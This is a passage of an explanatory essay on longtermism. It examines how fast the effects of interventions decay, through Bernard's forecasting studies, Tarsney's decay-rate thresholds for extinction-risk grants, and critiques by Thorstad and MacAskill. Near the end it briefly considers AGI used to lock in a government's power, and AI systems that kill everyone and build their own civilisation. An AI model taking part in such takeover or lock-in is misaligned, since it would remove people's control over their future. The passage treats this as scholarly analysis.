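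### Do people forecast better than the index?

Bernard also tested human forecasters in *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), in which 511 people made 25,980 forecasts about seven trials with results at five years or later. Under the project plan, participants would see only the early results, typically from two years after the start. Bernard notes that most forecasting research is about what the world will be like, whereas anyone choosing between actions needs to know what difference an action will make.

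Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people, but neither consistently beat simple benchmarks. Advice on good forecasting and extra details about the programme or the local setting made no detectable difference. In a report to Manifund, the site where he raised money for the study, Bernard wrote that all three groups were overconfident. The experienced forecasters were better than the academics at judging the range of likely effects, but not at naming the most likely effect.

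People and the surrogate index seem to err in opposite directions. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 research projects posted on a prediction platform between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger.

Forecasts of the state of the world can remain reliable for longer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested simple statistical models on ten economic variables in many countries. Some models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell inside their predicted ranges about as often as they should. A well-calibrated range may still be too wide to be very useful. For variables that tend to return to an average, the error in these models stops growing after a while.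 For variables that drift, the best-performing model was a random walk, in which error variance grows linearly with time, as Bernard assumed for the effects of interventions. Nobody knows which pattern the effects of interventions follow.

Old forecasts do little to show how well early results predict effects decades later. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score. Bernard and Vivalt address the problem in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay written in response, they conclude that near-term forecasts can be informative but become fragile when people apply them to unfamiliar conditions.

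The essay assumes that forecasting skill falls by a constant percentage each year, and proposes to measure that rate by scoring forecasts at successive dates. The choice of curve matters a great deal. Bernard's weight is about 76% after 20 years and 10% after 561 years. A curve that passes through the same point at year 20 but falls by a constant percentage each year would drop to 0.04% by year 561.

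## How slowly must effects decay for the far future to matter most?

Nobody has measured how fast effects fade over thousands of years, so Tarsney asks how low the decay rate must be before an attempt to improve the far future does more good than an established health charity.

### Two ways to spend $1 million

Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries. Vitamin A supplements save a life for roughly $3,000, so the grant saves about 333 people. If each gains 30 years of healthy life, the total is 10,000 years, which Tarsney uses as his unit of value. The other grant pays for research on pandemics that might drive humanity extinct. This grant is better if its expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, is more than one unit.

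He counts only what the research grant achieves more than 1,000 years from now. Its starting effect, p, is how much it raises the probability that humanity survives until then. To get a deliberately low figure, he supposes that if all of humanity spent the thousand years working only on its survival, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

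From year 1,000 on, exogenous nullifying events (ENEs) can cancel the difference. A negative ENE, such as a war or a pathogen, destroys the civilisation that the grant helped to save. A positive ENE creates a civilisation after humanity has died out, either because another species on Earth evolves intelligence or because aliens arrive. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. The decay rate r is the combined yearly rate of both kinds, so it reflects complement persistence as well as persistence.

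### The threshold on Earth and in space

In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and every year of civilisation has the same value, v. The grant's expected value is

p × v × ∫ exp(−rt) dt,

where t runs from year 1,000 until the Earth becomes uninhabitable some 500 million years later. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly today's level, which is 600,000 units. Unless r is tiny, the integral is close to 1/r, the average wait for the first ENE. The grant's value is then p × v / r, so it beats public health if r is below p × v. On these figures r must be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, a half-life of about 58 million years.

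Tarsney considers that very demanding. But the threshold rises in proportion to p and v. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the future civilisation is worth 100 times as much as today's, r need only be below 0.006, which means a half-life longer than 116 years.

The cubic growth model adds the value of settling other stars:

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) × exp(−rt) dt.

Here n(t) is the number of stars that settlers have reached by time t, and w is the yearly value of life around each one. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, starting in year 1,000, and that the average star supports 300 million people. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. While they remain within the Milky Way, the space part of the formula is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴, so dividing r by 10 multiplies its value by 10,000.

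In this model, the grant is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 a year, a half-life of about 5,100 years. At that rate, the most valuable time comes about 22,000 years after settlement begins, when people would live in a million star systems, and 99% of the value arrives within 75,000 years. Tarsney suggests that longtermists may have reason to think in thousands or millions of years, rather than billions or trillions.

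Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of an earlier version of Tarsney's paper, object that the decay starts only after 1,000 years. Anyone who doubts that effects persist will doubt that they last 1,000 years. Formally, Tarsney avoids the problem because he defines p as the change in probability at year 1,000, after any earlier fading. But people usually estimate how much a project reduces risk in the near future. The last column of the table shows how much this matters by treating p as the effect today and applying the same decay rate from now on.

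| Model | p | Civilisation on Earth | r must be below | Half-life needed, decay from year 1,000 | Half-life needed, decay from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | As valuable as today | 0.000000012 | 58 million years | 58 million years |
| Earth only | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 times as valuable | 0.006 | 116 years | 480 years |
| Earth only | 10⁻⁷ | As valuable as today | 0.06 | 12 years | 230 years |
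| Space settlement | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | As valuable as today | 0.000135 | 5,100 years | 5,300 years |

The value of 10⁻⁷ for p follows from an estimate, cited by Tarsney, that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. If reducing the risk is that cheap, the grant may be justified without counting the far future, because, as Friedman and colleagues point out, extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Seven billion people with 40 years left each would lose 280 billion years of life. (The critique gives 28 billion, but its inputs imply ten times that.) A one-in-ten-million chance of preventing near-term extinction is therefore worth 28,000 years of life, or almost three units. The decay rate is decisive mainly if extinction risk is much harder to reduce than this estimate implies.

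### When the decay rate is unknown

Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1% a year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. Because the range is so wide, a single best guess is misleading. If humanity settles space and r is 10⁻⁶, the research grant is worth about 47 million units. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 10⁻⁶ or less. This one-in-a-million possibility alone adds about 47 units to the grant's expected value, so the grant easily beats public health.

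The lowest plausible rate dominates in the long run because effects that decay faster have already disappeared. Suppose r has a 99.9% chance of being 0.001 and a 0.1% chance of being 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 years, the overall chance that the effect survives is about one in a thousand, and 96% of that chance comes from the lower rate. Tarsney explains the same result in terms of learning. Thousands of years without an ENE are evidence that ENEs are rare, so the yearly chance of an ENE, given that none has happened yet, falls over time even though the true rate is constant.

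This makes the case for longtermism depend on very small probabilities. In the 47-unit example, the chance that the grant makes the difference and the future is also of the favourable kind is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should act on such odds, a worry they call fanaticism. Tarsney proposes measuring the problem by ignoring the best and worst outcomes, a little at a time, until the ranking of the two grants changes. If p were 10⁻⁷ and the favourable assumptions were each more likely than not, one would have to ignore probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or more to change the ranking. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but uncertain for people wary of tiny probabilities.

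Friedman and colleagues also object to how Tarsney handles bad futures. In his most optimistic scenario, structures around each star capture its energy and run computers that support 10²⁵ happy simulated lives. He gives this scenario a chance of at least one in a million and assumes that all the less favourable ones are, on average, at least neutral. But simulated lives could also be miserable. A future as bad as his best one is good would cancel the value of the scenario with 300 million people per star, even if the bad future were a thousand trillion times less likely. Friedman and colleagues doubt that this overturns his conclusion and note that it could strengthen the case for working to prevent such futures.

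Tarsney himself raises a related doubt. Civilisation might survive for a very long time but drift between good and bad political systems or moral norms. If so, its value would not persist, and saving it might be worth little on average. He thinks the good and bad are unlikely to balance so exactly.

### What could justify a value for r?

The half-lives estimated from historical evidence are far too short to meet the cubic model's threshold. An effect with a half-life of 200 years decays by about 0.35% a year, so about 3% of it remains after 1,000 years. At that rate, with Tarsney's cautious figures, the research grant would be worth about six millionths of a unit even if humanity settled space.

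But persistence studies measure differences between places in a world that survived. Such differences can fade because people migrate, poor regions catch up or governments change the law. None of these processes would bring people back after extinction. The gap between two Peruvian districts also doesn't indicate how often civilisations die out or how soon another species would replace them.

For survival, Tarsney estimates the two parts of r separately. He assumes that the risk of extinction is at most 1% a year today and will not be higher in the far future. The most pessimistic academic estimate he found, a 50% chance of extinction within a century, implies 0.7% a year. He thinks the chance of a replacement civilisation appearing is at most one in a million per year, but the evidence hardly constrains this rate. Plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe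 span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

Tarsney also says that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could by itself push r above the steady-state threshold. For that, one would have to be almost certain to evolve within 500 million years, since a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year gives a probability of 99.75% over that time. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the probability at more than 50% if most other mammals survive. A 50% probability over 500 million years implies a rate of only 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ a year, well below the threshold.

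Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for survival, because later generations can more easily undo such reforms, or would have made them anyway. The historical half-lives are a better guide here, since many effects economists study work through institutions, trust and beliefs.

### Constant decay or 1/t?

The thresholds also depend on the shape of decay. Under 1/t decay, unlike decay at a constant rate, the total benefit has no upper limit, but this makes little difference on Earth. With Bernard's forecast weights, 500 million years of constant benefit count as only about 990 years' worth. The research grant is then worth about a hundred-thousandth of a unit in the steady-state model with Tarsney's cautious figures.

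Space settlement changes this, because a benefit that grows as the cube of time still grows as the square of time when divided by time. If Bernard's weights replaced the constant decay in Tarsney's cubic model, the grant's value would pass one unit after about 96,000 years and keep growing for as long as settlement continued at the same pace.

However, such a replacement would confuse how forecasts fade with how the effect itself fades. If both apply, one should multiply Bernard's weight by Tarsney's chance of survival. Any constant r above zero then makes the total finite again, even with cubic growth.

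Even if an effect decays at a constant rate r, uncertainty about r can make the expected effect fall roughly as 1/t for large t. Suppose someone thinks r averages m and considers higher values exponentially less likely. The average of exp(−rt) is then 1 / (1 + mt). How much the far future matters therefore depends on how much probability one gives to rates very close to zero, and no historical data can settle that.

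### The case that effects fade or cancel

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that a few choices may rest on their far-future effects but argues that most should not. One of his reasons is that actions rarely have large effects that last. He cites the recovery of Japan's bombed cities and research on Vietnam, where the areas American forces bombed most heavily were no poorer or less populated than others a few decades later. He regards the lasting effects that economists have reported as few and disputed, and notes that most of their causes, such as the slave trades, also had enormous immediate effects.

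This is good evidence that cities and regions recover from great damage. It is weaker evidence about extinction, which would leave nobody to rebuild. It also relies on studies that often cannot detect a moderate effect.

He next argues that lasting effects may be impossible to predict. He calls this "washing out", using the phrase more narrowly than the general claim that effects disappear. He writes that Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped Western history, but that it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. As in Bernard's model, if we start out believing that good and bad effects are equally likely, noisy forecasts give us little reason to change that belief, so the possible benefits and harms largely cancel in the expected value.

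The cancellation would have to be nearly complete to defeat Tarsney's argument. If it removed 99% of the research grant's expected value, the threshold for r in the cubic model would fall only about threefold, corresponding to a half-life of roughly 16,000 years.

Thorstad makes an exception for asteroids, because astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead and preventing extinction could have a lasting effect. A search that the United States began funding in the 1990s has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. He estimates that this comes to $7 per future life saved, using the lowest of several estimates of the future population. However, his own inputs give about $42,000, because the $7 figure leaves out the one-in-6,000 chance per century that such an asteroid hits the Earth. The best health charities save lives for less than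 $42,000, so the search is more cost-effective than they are only on a larger estimate of the future population.

For other extinction risks, he poses a dilemma. If risk is high and stays high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little because another will soon follow. With a 50% risk every century, a civilisation that escapes one disaster lasts only another 144 years on average. In Tarsney's terms, r is too high. If risk is low, catastrophes are hard to identify and prevent, so p is too small.

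The far future could still matter most if risk is high now and much lower later. Longtermists who expect this call the present a "time of perils". Thorstad has argued against the idea, and Tarsney calls it plausible but highly speculative. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less from engineered pathogens or hostile AI. Most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace them.

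### The case that some changes could last

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is one such hole. They suggest that advanced AI systems could create others, because people can copy the systems' code from one machine to the next indefinitely.

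In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that past instability is a poor guide to the future because its main causes may end. Those causes are that rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could remove them. A dominant government could train an AGI to uphold a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. The government could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in a similar way.

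He adds that a government would not need permanent control from the start. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance that the government is still in power is about 50% after 1,000 years and 17% after a million. Under a constant decay rate, an effect that halved in 1,000 years would be practically gone after 20,000.

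MacAskill also thinks longtermists overrate how special extinction is. He believes that if humanity died out, another species or aliens would probably build a civilisation in our place, and that this might reduce the value of preventing extinction by around 75%. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, the universe would still contain a civilisation. Preventing this would improve the far future only if human civilisation would be better than the AI one.

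These arguments are about technology that does not yet exist, so they give possible causes of a very low r but no measurement of it. They also don't show whether anyone can steer the result. Thorstad gives the example of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. They put at least $30 million into OpenAI to make AI development safer, but many later concluded that the company had not been a strong advocate of safety. Thorstad suggests that the money may even have increased the danger.

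MacAskill gives an example of how an effect might last longer than anyone could have foreseen. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has survived for more than two centuries. If the country leads in AGI and builds those values into lasting institutions, he writes, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. They could have hoped for that in 1787 without being able to predict the technology that would make it possible.
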